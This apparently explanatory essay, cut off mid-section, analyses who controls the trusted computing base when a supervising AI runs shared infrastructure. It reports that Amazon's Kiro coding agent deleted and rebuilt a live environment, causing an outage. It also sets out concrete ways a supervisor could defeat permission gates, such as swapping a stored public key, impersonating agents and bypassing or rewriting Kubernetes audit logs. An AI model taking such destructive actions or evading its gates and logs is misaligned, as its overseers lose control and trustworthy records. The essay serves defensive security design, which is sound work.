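# Who owns the trusted computing base when a supervising AI runs the infrastructure

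## Why permissions cannot bind whoever runs the layer beneath them

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, software and keys whose failure or misuse can break the system's security rules. In most organisations, human administrators and the cloud companies that rent out the machines install the TCB, patch it, restart it and guard its keys. An AI system can do this work too, but this creates a difficulty when the same AI also oversees other AIs.

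Suppose a company has a central AI, the supervisor, oversee a number of local agents and run the shared machines they work on. Each local agent is an AI with its own workspace on those machines, and it acts for a principal, the person or firm whose interests it serves. To keep the supervisor from meddling, the company adds a request-gated rule, under which the supervisor may act inside an agent's workspace only after that agent has asked. But some program has to check whether the agent asked, and that program runs on machines the supervisor can change.

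Nearly all the evidence on this problem comes from human operators, such as system administrators, hosting companies, and thieves with stolen credentials. The technical problem is the same with an AI, since a memory cell takes a new value regardless of who writes it, but the deterrents that restrain people apply poorly. An administrator who reads a customer's files risks dismissal or prosecution, and may need a colleague's help. A rule that two administrators must approve each change assumes two people who might disagree, so two copies of one AI model can comply with it while adding very little protection.

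### What sits beneath a program

A program on a rented server depends on several layers of machinery, and the operator of each has some hold over the layers above.

| Layer | What it does | What its operator can do to the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Executes every instruction and enforces the boundaries between programs' memory | Return false results or ignore a boundary |
| Firmware | Runs first at power-on and loads the next layer | Load an altered hypervisor |
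| Hypervisor | Creates virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system | Read, change, copy or pause a virtual machine |
| Operating system | Divides one machine among programs and files | Read or change any program or file on that machine |
| Orchestration layer | Decides which programs run on which machines, with which credentials | Start a different program under an agent's credentials |
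| Key store | Keeps secret keys and uses them on request | Sign in an agent's name or decrypt its files |
| Application | The agent itself | Nothing lies above it |

Whoever operates the orchestration layer and the key store decides what runs under the agent's name, even though neither component needs access to the agent's memory. Both sit beside the agent more than beneath it, so the picture of a stack is slightly misleading.

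Lecture slides from CERCS, a Georgia Tech research centre, offer a truism (2008): "Whoever controls the lowest layer wins." The slides concern malicious software that has got into an operating system. A security program in the same operating system is poorly placed to find it, because the malicious software can remove itself from the list of running programs. The slides propose moving the security program into a separate virtual machine, with a hypervisor beneath both it and the operating system. This helps against the malicious software, but whoever runs the hypervisor still controls both virtual machines.

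### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of one checkpoint for every access comes from a problem the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, but had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Such a user could write a program that modified the operating system and switched off its controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run at every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

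The requirement that the reference monitor run at every access matters for a supervisor because any programs exempt from the check, Anderson reasoned, "must be considered part of the security apparatus" and meet the same conditions themselves. His example was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. To read a disk or print a page, the user's program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not qualify as the reference monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had repeatedly broken into it.

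An AI that runs the hypervisor is in the same position as that operating system. The permission check does not confine it, so it is part of the security apparatus, even though nobody can analyse a large AI model completely.

The Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a standard for evaluating computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", which together enforce the security policy. It also requires that these mechanisms be continuously protected against tampering. The glossary adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance, because even a perfect mechanism will enforce a wrong entry.

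*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the TCB by consequences rather than mechanisms, as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. Someone listing protection mechanisms might leave out the supervising AI, because nobody designed it as one. The consequence test must include it, because the AI could break the rules by misbehaving. That test is the better one here, and it also covers keys, since a misused signing key breaks the rules as surely as a faulty kernel (the core of an operating system) does.

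### Ambient authority, capabilities and a lost billing file

A supervisor may also break the rules by accident, and the way a system grants permission affects how easily that happens. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. File permissions work this way on Unix, the family of operating systems behind most servers. A program names a file, and the system allows or refuses access according to the account the program runs under.

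*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) provides the standard illustration. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s, kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs) in a directory called SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could collect usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

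Each piece of code had been correct when its author wrote it. The compiler used authority from both the operators and the user, but could not specify whose authority applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply that file as the output destination.

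Capabilities also suit temporary access. In the scheme that Miller and colleagues describe, Alice can give Bob access to Carol through a forwarding object that Alice controls. When Alice tells the object to stop forwarding, Bob keeps his token but can no longer use it to reach Carol. A local agent could give a supervisor access to one folder for an hour in the same way.

This is an improvement for a supervisor that means well. *Security Like It's 1977*, an essay by the security company Semgrep that applies Hardy's story to today's AI agents, traces the fault to permissions based on the compiler's identity rather than its task. A supervisor with an administrator's account has the same fault on a larger scale. If one agent asks it to tidy a file that belongs to another agent, the supervisor's own account will let it open the file.

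Capabilities cannot constrain a supervisor that runs the kernel. In most capability systems, programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel or the language runtime keeps them apart from ordinary data. Anyone who can alter the kernel can make as many as they like. Even a mathematical proof that the kernel's code is correct, like the one for seL4, does not determine who loads the kernel and receives the first capabilities.

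### Supervisor S and its five powers

In a small example, supervisor S runs a cluster of servers for three local agents. Agent A keeps the books of a small manufacturer, B buys parts for a competitor, and C drafts contracts for a law firm. S may enter A's workspace only with a request that A has signed. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check. A program called the gate stores A's public key, checks each request and opens the workspace if the signature is valid. S operates the hypervisor, the operating systems, the orchestration layer and the key store.

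Suppose the orchestration layer is Kubernetes, which is widely used for this purpose. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* presents role-based permissions as a key control for limiting people and programs to the access their roles require. Those permissions apply at the API server, the cluster's main entry point. Another page of the documentation, *Kubernetes API Server Bypass Risks* (2026), lists the ways around that server. Together, the hypervisor and these bypasses give S five powers over A, regardless of what the permissions allow.

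S can read A's memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, inspected the software in a virtual machine from outside it, to detect intruders from a place intruders could not easily reach. The hypervisor has access only to raw memory and processor registers, so they used their knowledge of the operating system's internal structures to interpret the raw values. Specialists call this difficulty the semantic gap. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in their survey *SoK*, report immense progress in overcoming it, though much of that progress came from trusting the inspected operating system again. That trust is a serious weakness when the operating system may supply false data, but the weakness hardly protects A, because A's operating system is an ordinary one and S probably installed it.

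S can use a hypervisor to write to the memory of A's machine as well as read it. By changing the result of a password check as it fails, S can log in to the machine without a password. Kubernetes stores the cluster's configuration, including its access rules, in a database called etcd. According to the Kubernetes project, changes made directly to etcd skip the vetting step, called admission control, and etcd has no permission levels in practice. Any certificate it accepts gives full access, and that typically includes certificates issued only for health checks.

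S can impersonate A. If S operates the key store that holds A's private key, S can have the store sign a request in A's name, and the gate will correctly find the signature valid. S can also start a second program with A's credentials. Kubernetes has a permission named "impersonate", one of three that *Understanding role-based access control in Kubernetes* (Whalen, 2022) singles out because their misuse can quietly bypass the built-in protections against gaining extra privileges.

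S can withhold service by stopping A's virtual machine, denying it processor time, dropping its messages, or failing to restart it after maintenance. The request-gated rule as written does not forbid any of this, because none of it involves entering A's workspace.

S can bypass the audit log or rewrite it. The Orange Book requires protected audit data so that investigators can trace a violation to whoever committed it. In Kubernetes, every server runs a component called the kubelet, and commands sent directly to it can run inside any program on that server without appearing in the Kubernetes audit log. The Kubernetes documentation also describes a way to start a program from a file on the server, under an invalid name, so that the API server never shows it. Only tools with access to that server can find the program, and S operates the server. The entries that do reach the log are stored as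 files on S's disks.

### The argument in steps

These powers have a common source, and the argument behind them is short.

1. A permission check is a computation on some state. The gate takes a request and a signature, uses its stored copy of A's public key and its list of requests already spent, and returns yes or no.
2. The gate's code, the public key and the list are stored values. So is the answer, in the moment between the check and the opening of the workspace.
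3. Whoever can write those values decides the answer.
4. S can write all of them, through the hypervisor, the operating system or the orchestration layer.
5. So the gate stops S only as long as S leaves the values alone. It binds S only if S chooses to be bound.

The least conspicuous way for S to get past the gate is to replace the public key stored there, which leaves the gate's code unchanged. The gate is supposed to check that each request has a valid signature under A's public key. S generates its own key pair, overwrites A's public key with its own, and signs the request itself. The gate then finds the signature valid, even though the signature scheme hasn't been broken. Afterwards S can put A's key back.

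A second gate that guards the first gate's memory does not help if S can write the second gate's memory too. Adding more gates fails for the same reason, unless the chain ends at some state that S cannot write.

The rule still has some value because it contains accidents. Anderson complained that the controls of his day served this purpose and assumed a benign environment. The gate will stop S from acting on a misread instruction or tidying the wrong agent's files, which is useful to a supervisor that intends to respect the rule. But the gate cannot give A's principal a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on S's intentions.

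### Keys that the supervisor does not hold

Cryptographers can reasonably reply that the state that decides access need not be near S. Lampson and colleagues point out that the evidence for an access decision may come from many databases and distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check it once it arrives. Only that algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the relevant keys need to be in the TCB. A signed message read from an untrusted disk is as trustworthy as one received directly from the signer, so neither the disk nor the network needs to be in the TCB.

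In the cluster, this removes much of S's power. Suppose the manufacturer runs A on a computer in its own office, keeps A's private key there, and encrypts and signs the books before sending them to S for storage. S cannot read the files it stores. It also cannot pass off a payment order as A's, because the manufacturer's bank keeps its own copy of A's public key on its own machines. S cannot write to the bank's memory, so it cannot substitute k_S for k_A, and the fourth step of the argument is false in this case.

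But this reply depends on A running somewhere other than S's cluster. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson and colleagues, assumes that the encrypted channels and each machine's hardware and local operating system are trustworthy, and analyzes everything else. The question here is whether that assumption holds on S's cluster. A has to decrypt the books to work on them, so if A runs on the cluster, S's hypervisor can read the decrypted pages in memory.

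Keeping just the signing key in the office helps less than one might expect. S can alter A's program so that it sends the office a payment order of S's choosing. The office will sign it, unless someone there reads what they sign. (Some processors encrypt a virtual machine's memory against the hypervisor, which is an attempt to let A compute on S's hardware while keeping S out.)

| Power | A's keys and work both on S's cluster | A's signing key outside, A's work on the cluster | A's keys and work outside, S only stores and carries data |
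|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | Yes | No, apart from sizes and timing |
| Alter | Yes | Yes, before anything reaches the signer | Only detectably, apart from returning old copies |
| Impersonate | Yes | Yes, if the signer signs whatever arrives | No |
| Withhold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the record | Yes | Yes, by falsifying entries at their origin | Only entries of which no outsider has a copy |

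S can answer a request for the current books with last month's, correctly encrypted and signed. The signature proves who wrote them but doesn't prove that they are the latest. The reader can detect the substitution only by keeping a version number or fingerprint of the newest copy somewhere S cannot write.

The row for withholding never changes. When cryptography defeats alteration, it does so by detecting it. The damaged file fails its check, and the reader discards it and is left without the file. Lampson and colleagues call a system fail-secure if a broken untrusted part may lead it to refuse access it should have granted but never to grant access it should have refused. That is the right way to fail for A's secrets, but it means S can cause an outage in A's work at any time. Their paper sets availability aside in a footnote, on the ground that the access control model is less useful for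 it.

No arrangement of keys can force S to run its processors. The manufacturer can keep a second copy of A with another host, which makes an outage easier to survive, but S can still withhold everything it supplies. The argument therefore always holds for withholding. Whether it holds for reading, altering, impersonating and rewriting the record depends on where the keys are and where the computation happens.

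### Four senses of owning the base

Once keys and computation can sit in different places, the cluster's TCB can have more than one owner. A party can own it by operating it, holding its root keys, being able to check it from outside, or being able to revoke it. S might own it in all four ways, or four different parties might each own it in one.

Operating the TCB means starting, stopping, patching and repairing it. S owns the cluster in this sense from the outset. Operating the TCB always gives the operator the power to withhold, but whether the operator has any of the other powers depends on who holds the remaining kinds of ownership.

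A root key is the signing key from which all other keys or software approvals in a system derive their validity. Its public half, stored by those who check signatures, is the trust anchor. In the boot procedure that Lampson and colleagues describe, the code that runs when a machine starts up stores either the fingerprints of the programs it may load or the public key of whoever may approve them. The holder of the matching private key decides what software the machine will accept, possibly without physical access to it. If S holds that key, S can approve an altered hypervisor, and the machine will load it as approved software. If someone else holds the key, and S cannot overwrite the stored public key, S can restart the machine but cannot change what it runs at startup.

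A remote party usually checks a machine through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the software it has loaded. Attestation gives A's principal no control over the machine, but the principal can refuse to send the books until the result is satisfactory. Attestation depends on a hardware root of trust, a chip component that starts the boot process and certifies what was loaded, and everyone has to assume that this component is sound. If S can write to it, S controls the contents of the signed statement.

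Revoking a key or an approval means making others stop accepting it. This is hard because a source of revocation information should be both very secure and always reachable, and those aims conflict. Lampson and colleagues require two sources to agree: a highly secure one whose statements last a long time, and a highly available one whose statements expire quickly. An attacker who captures the available source can at most delay revocation.

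S carries the cluster's messages, so a notice withdrawing S's credentials may never arrive if it has to cross S's network. Short lifetimes also address this problem. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, a delegation of authority lasts about thirty minutes unless the party that granted it renews it. Under that design, if the outside parties that check S's credentials keep their own clocks, S gains nothing by blocking messages, because its credentials expire without renewal.

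## AI agents that operate cloud systems, and the permission layers built over them

Commercial AI agents already fill part of supervisor S's role in the example. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems. At first the agent could only read those systems, but within a year AWS extended it to change them too.

### From reading to writing

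In December 2025 AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions, enough to see configurations, performance figures and logs. According to AWS, the agent's tools still could not change a customer's resources as of June 2026, though they could open tickets and support cases.

The agent works through a role in the customer's own account, not through an employee's login. A role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. Only the DevOps Agent service can use the role that AWS sets up for investigations, and only when it is working for the customer who owns the account. This restriction guards against the confused deputy problem that Hardy described. The service has access to many customers' accounts, and without the restriction one customer might get it to use another's account.

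Even an agent that changes nothing can have a lot of power. AWS's *What's new*, a running list of changes to the product, records that from 5 August 2026 customers could let the agent use kms:Decrypt, the permission to have AWS's key store decrypt data. The agent never sees the key, but it doesn't need to. (Using keys without taking them was also enough for the thieves who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.)

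On 25 August AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent create or change resources when a person asks it to. They are off until a customer enables the feature and gives the agent a second role. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action on every resource, except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities, credentials and sharing. The exceptions don't cover the key store, the virtual machines or CloudTrail, the service that keeps an account's audit log.

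The agent never works with all of these permissions at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature in the week of its release and quotes AWS's guide, which calls the role a ceiling. A person has to approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. Four sets decide what it can do:

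- R, the actions that the role permits
- L, the actions on a list of supported ones that AWS maintains
- P, the operation that a person has just approved
- D, the actions that the agent refuses even with approval

The agent can carry out only the actions in (R ∩ L ∩ P) \ D. The customer controls R, the person at the screen chooses P, and AWS maintains L and D. D, the set of refused actions, includes deleting resources and passing a role to another service, which could indirectly widen the agent's reach. It also includes changing a permissions boundary, which caps what a role may do. Takayama reports that this change is refused because such boundaries constrain the agent, so the agent should not be able to change them. For the same reason, S should not be able to write to the gate's memory.

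Takayama tested the agent's repairs on two faults. In one test, Takayama deleted a firewall rule to cut an application off from its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a repair plan, but could not carry it out because the action that restores such a rule was in R but not in L. In the other test, a network route was missing. The agent asked to add it, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered. AWS's *ApprovalAction* explains that the agent's run pauses, a request with an identifier goes to the user, and the run resumes when a decision on that request comes back.

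So a commercial product already has a request-gated rule for an AI's changes, and the rule can bind the AI because AWS runs the gate. The limit is firm if ordinary code composes the policy restricting the agent's temporary credentials, but much weaker if the AI model does. According to the guide, the agent composes the policy, but AWS uses "the agent" to mean both the model and the software around it, so it's unclear which one does.

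The person approving an action relies on a diagnosis by the agent that proposed it, which weakens approval as a safeguard. The restricted credentials limit the agent to the approved action, but they can't ensure that the action is a good idea.

The role alone would give the agent much of what S has. Many virtual machines on AWS run a management program called SSM Agent. AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* warns that anyone allowed to send commands to this program has root permissions, which give full control of the machine's operating system. With root permissions on the machine where the gate runs, an operator could replace A's public key without touching the hypervisor. The ready-made policy permits sending such commands, asking the key store to sign things, and switching off the audit log. Apart from the human approval, only AWS's list and its refusals prevent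 the agent from taking these actions. A customer who doesn't want to depend on AWS's list can write a narrower role, because an operation outside R fails even after approval.

AWS's *Document history* entries of 2 December 2026 call the product AWS Ops Agent and describe repair plans that run in stages, which a person can stop or roll back. Since November, customers have been able to connect a whole organisation's accounts. One Agent Space, which holds an agent's settings and permissions, can now lead others and filter the investigations they escalate. This begins to resemble a supervisor with local agents. AWS also advertises that the agent checks that each action is safe before running it, which should catch some mistakes, though the agent is checking its own actions.

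These agents work on the customer's side of the cloud. AWS still operates the hypervisors, the key store and the identity system beneath them.

### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

AI tools have also changed systems on the provider's side. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. According to the newspaper, AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. In this case the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

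Amazon rejected this account of the cause. It blamed user error, saying that misconfigured access had given the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

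The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Kiro had ambient authority, meaning it could delete the environment because of whose session it worked in, although nobody had specifically granted it that deletion. The permission system enforced what someone had configured. The Orange Book's glossary anticipated this failure when it made correct enforcement depend on correct entries. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same. But a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix it, and before the incident AWS may have been relying on that hesitation without documenting it as a control.

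DevOps Agent refuses to delete resources, even with approval, which would block a plan like Kiro's. Peer review would probably have caught Kiro's plan too, unless the reviewer was another copy of Kiro.

### Four permission layers and what they trust

Several authors have proposed gates for AI agents in general. Four designs published in 2026 follow Anderson's reference monitor closely. In each, the AI model proposes an action, and an ordinary program outside the model allows or blocks it.

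Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why the model should not decide for itself what it may do. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text, so an attacker who writes one of the documents can imitate whatever marks a genuine instruction. Training can make the model harder to fool, but can't guarantee that it will never mistake planted text for a genuine instruction.

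Trinity restricts the model to proposing actions from a fixed list. A function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. A trusted adapter then carries out whatever σ allows. If an AI research assistant reads a PDF containing hidden instructions to email the user's private key to a stranger, the model may well propose the email. The function denies the action because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it.

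Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if σ is implemented correctly and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can bring about a denied action. This is nearly true by definition, so the guarantee depends on whether those conditions hold. The TCB contains the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the label checker, the adapters and the audit log. The threat model covers people who plant or influence what the agent reads, but not whoever administers the machine. S could change σ's output in memory, so it would not need clever text to get past σ.

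Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe a larger control plane that also schedules agents, manages their memory and issues their capabilities. Its TCB includes the policy engine, the capability checks, the layer that mediates tool calls, the sandbox controls and the audit system. Language models and other components that give probabilistic answers are outside it. The design depends on the ordinary operating system underneath, which remains the only route to the hardware. An agent that can open its own network connection can bypass the control plane, so Linux or Windows has to block such connections, and whoever administers the operating system can unblock them.

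Sharma and Shah list a compromised control plane among their threats, but none of their enforcement principles addresses it specifically. The closest is a rule that the system should deny actions when the policy engine is out of service. This rule doesn't help against S, because a policy engine that S has altered stays in service and returns the answers S has set it to return.

They also warn that individually harmless actions can add up to harm, such as a series of changes that each weaken a configuration slightly. This also applies to AWS's approvals, where a person judges one operation at a time.

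*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) requires a signed permit between an agent's decision and the resulting action. It first rewrites the proposed action into a standard form, so that requests that differ only in format get the same fingerprint. It then checks the action against the current policy and the state of the system. If the action passes, Faramesh signs a permit tied to that fingerprint, and the program that carries out actions refuses anything without a valid permit.

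Fatmi tested this on one workstation. None of the 10,000 direct tool calls made without a permit ran, and a million duplicate requests produced no double execution. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means about one attempt in 770 got through. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate probes that never received permits, but if Faramesh blocked those probes, they should not have lowered the figure.

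Fatmi tested five kinds of bypass, all from the agent's side: calling a tool directly, going through different client software, reusing an old permit, sending duplicates, and relying on an outdated policy. In the tests, the deciding program and its log were on the same workstation. If S administered that workstation, S could make the program sign any permit.

Permits allow a safer arrangement because different parties can own the machine that signs a permit and the machine that acts on it. For example, if an outside firm signs the permit and the manufacturer's bank checks it before paying, S can't write to either machine.

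### PunkGo and the person with root access

PunkGo, the system described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), records what AI agents do on a personal computer so that the owner can later prove what happened. Zhang calls it a "sovereignty kernel", but it is an ordinary program running on an operating system, which was Windows 11 in the tests. PunkGo's TCB consists of the event log, a ledger of each agent's budget, a boundary checker, a payload validator and a component that produces proofs. Zhang also assumes that the hardware works correctly.

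The log is a Merkle tree. PunkGo computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. PunkGo can show that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 with only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Zhang tested the protection by bypassing PunkGo and altering the third of five entries directly in storage. The altered entry failed its check against the original root.

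That check works only if someone has kept an earlier root of the tree outside the host. Zhang distinguishes two levels of adversary. Level 1 adversaries are agents without special privileges, and all of PunkGo's guarantees apply to them. Level 2 adversaries have root access to the host, so they can stop the program, edit the stored entries and build a new tree over them. PunkGo does not defend against Level 2, and because the new tree is consistent, checking it alone does not reveal the forgery. Zhang suggests publishing roots to an outside service, and lists running PunkGo inside protected hardware as future work.

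Leaving out Level 2 makes sense on a personal computer, because the person with root access is usually the person the record is for and has little reason to forge it. But on S's cluster, S has root access, and the record is supposed to document S's own conduct.

Even if the host is honest, the log proves only what the agent reported. The agent runs each command itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not whether the command ran as described. PunkGo does not log attempts that the boundary checker rejects.

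| System | Inside its TCB | Main adversary | The host's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity (Bhattarai and Vu) | Parser, policy engine, label checker, tool adapters, audit log | Someone who plants text for the model to read | Absent from the threat model |
| Agent Operating Systems (Sharma and Shah) | Policy engine, capability checks, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit system | Misled or misbehaving agents, compromised tools | Trusted to keep agents from going around the control plane |
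| Faramesh (Fatmi) | In effect, the deciding program, its signing key and log, and the program that acts | An agent whose reasoning is compromised | Plays no part in the five bypass tests |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | Event log, budget ledger, boundary checker, payload validator, proof component | Agents without special privileges | Expressly excluded, as Level 2 |

This is a reasonable way to build a gate for agents, since every gate has to run on something. But installing any of the four on S's cluster would tighten control over A, B and C but not over S. It could even add to S's power, because S would run the policy engine and could use it to block an action by A that A's principal wants.

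### The case for leaving the lower layer with the supervisor

There are still good reasons to let S run the infrastructure. A security flaw in the hypervisor exposes all three agents, and S could install the fix within minutes at any hour. AWS advertises that its agent cuts the time to resolve an incident from hours to minutes. S can also contain an agent that misbehaves, because a program beneath the agent can stop it without its cooperation. In an emergency, S can shut an agent down without having to find a key holder first. If something goes wrong, the principals can hold one party responsible, instead of a host, a key holder and an auditor who blame one another.

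Emergency shutdown is the easiest of these to grant, because it requires only the power to withhold service, which S has however the keys are arranged. But stopping the machine may not be enough. Sharma and Shah point out that an agent can leave tool calls running elsewhere and credentials that still work, so a proper shutdown also cancels those calls and revokes those credentials. S can have the authority to revoke A's credentials without the authority to use them. Someone else needs a way to shut down S that doesn't go through S's own orchestration layer.

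Containing an agent mostly means pausing its virtual machine or cutting its network connection, but deciding when to do so is harder. Evidence of an agent's plans may exist only in its memory, which is where Garfinkel and Rosenblum's tool looked for intruders. A supervising AI that cannot read memory will miss some of what it could otherwise have caught.

Sharma and Shah would restrict or quarantine an agent on signs such as repeated refusals by the policy engine, suspicious patterns of tool use, failed integrity checks and data of an unexpected classification. S can still detect most of these signs at the gate. It could then pause the agent and leave any examination of the memory to an investigator whom the principals have chosen. An ordinary hypervisor that can pause a machine can also read its memory, so this division needs hardware that separates the power to pause from the power to read.

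The argument from patching is the strongest. A patch is new code beneath the agents, and if S may install any code, it can install a hypervisor that copies A's memory. The usual answer is to separate approving from installing. An outside party holds the root key and signs each release, and S installs signed releases as fast as it can. Fatmi objects that people cannot review every action an AI proposes, because the proposals come far faster than anyone can read them. But hypervisor releases require few approvals, so the objection is weaker here than for everyday actions.

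The difficult case is a flaw that attackers are exploiting while the approver is asleep. S can stop the affected machines until the signature arrives, which avoids a breach but causes an outage. The manufacturer can probably manage without its bookkeeping agent for a night. A hospital might not manage without the agent that runs its drug supplies, and might reasonably let S install unsigned patches in an emergency, for a limited time and with a record kept outside the cluster. It would then have to accept that S controls the whole trusted computing base during that time, and perhaps afterwards, since an unsigned patch could contain something that remains.

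Having one accountable party is a weaker reason for giving S complete ownership than it sounds, because S would also own the log and could rewrite the evidence needed to hold it to account. Common ownership also doesn't settle who is at fault. In the Kiro case, Amazon owned the coding agent, the permissions and the affected system, and people still disagreed about whether to blame the tool or the engineer's access.

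A supervising AI cannot pay damages or lose its job, so responsibility falls on the company that deploys it. The company can bear that responsibility just as well when an outsider holds the signing key. AWS records in CloudTrail who approved each directed action its agent takes, so a person can be held responsible for a change without owning the machines it was made on.

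## The Binance theft of October 2026: using keys without taking them

A cryptocurrency exchange holds coins for its customers and moves them on request. Each coin is an entry in a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep copies of. These computers accept a transfer only if it has a valid signature from the sending account. S could defeat the gate on its own cluster by swapping a stored public key, but it could not defeat this check that way because the copies of the ledger are on other people's machines.

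On 29 October 2026 thieves moved about $6.34 billion out of accounts belonging to Binance, the world's largest exchange, using genuine signatures produced by Binance's own systems. The thieves had permission to start a program in the right part of Binance's infrastructure, which was as useful to them as having a key. As far as anyone has found, they never had a copy of one.

Nearly all the detail comes from Binance's initial report, published on 3 November. The total may still change as Binance reconciles its accounts and prices move, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance plans to invite independent experts to review its findings but has set no date. Binance has already revised its explanation once. It first suspected a single compromised laptop and then found more points of breach, as The Straits Times' *Gone in 20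 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) reported the day after the theft.

### Three engineers and a deployment token

The intrusion began in June, when a Binance engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed an altered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. The engineer deployed software for Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold its coins. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what work the engineer and several colleagues did, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

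In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment to a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran malicious code, which Binance's security software did not detect.

On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to get into two more machines. One belonged to the deployment engineer from June and held a token that let anyone holding it deploy containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. The other belonged to a programmer on the wallet team. Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged on to the programmer's computer, used the deployment engineer's credentials to deploy a container, and started a malicious script. This let them reach the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets,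 and the first coins left at 20:05 UTC.

The attack needed only one engineer who could use the AI tool and another who could start programs able to reach the signing service. None of the three engineers needed permission to pay out Binance's money.

Muncaster does not say what the AI tool was permitted to do. It evidently provided a way to get from one employee's machine to two others, and Binance has since rebuilt the tool along with its access controls. One plausible explanation, though I am not confident in it, is that the tool had wider permissions than the employee using it, so anyone who took over that employee's session could use them. A supervising AI with an account on every machine would be a much larger target of the same kind.

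These attackers spent almost five months getting into a position to run a program that could reach the signing service. S has that position from its first day because it operates the orchestration layer.

### Why permission to start a program was enough

The rules of Kubernetes show why a deployment token can be so valuable, though Binance may have used other orchestration software. Kubernetes divides a cluster into compartments called namespaces, which can contain secrets (stored passwords and keys) and service accounts (identities that programs act under). An administrator might let a developer start programs in a namespace but not read its secrets.

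That restriction achieves little. The Kubernetes project's own guidance on role-based access control warns that permission to create a workload (a program for the cluster to run) implicitly gives access to the secrets in the same namespace. It also gives the powers of every service account there, since a workload can run as any of them. For a namespace n:

create workloads in n ⇒ use every secret in n, and act as every service account in n

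Suppose a developer requests the signing service's password from Kubernetes. Kubernetes denies the request because the developer has no permission to read secrets. The developer then asks it to start a small program whose description includes a line requesting that password as a file. Kubernetes confirms that the developer may start programs and supplies the file. The program reads the password and prints it. Kubernetes has worked as designed, because programs need passwords to do their work and the orchestration layer is meant to supply them.

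With a valid credential, the new program can send the signing service a request that looks like any other. The service is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has authority over the wallets and uses that authority for a requester whose purpose it can't check.

Companies can make such a token less dangerous. The Kubernetes guidance recommends separate namespaces for programs that need different levels of trust, so a token for the website's namespace wouldn't give access to the wallets' namespace. A company can also require a second engineer to approve each deployment, or allow only programs with an approved signature to start. Any of these measures might have stopped or delayed the thieves. But they are all settings in the orchestration layer, so on S's cluster they would constrain the engineers but not S, which could change the settings.

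### Copying a key and using a key

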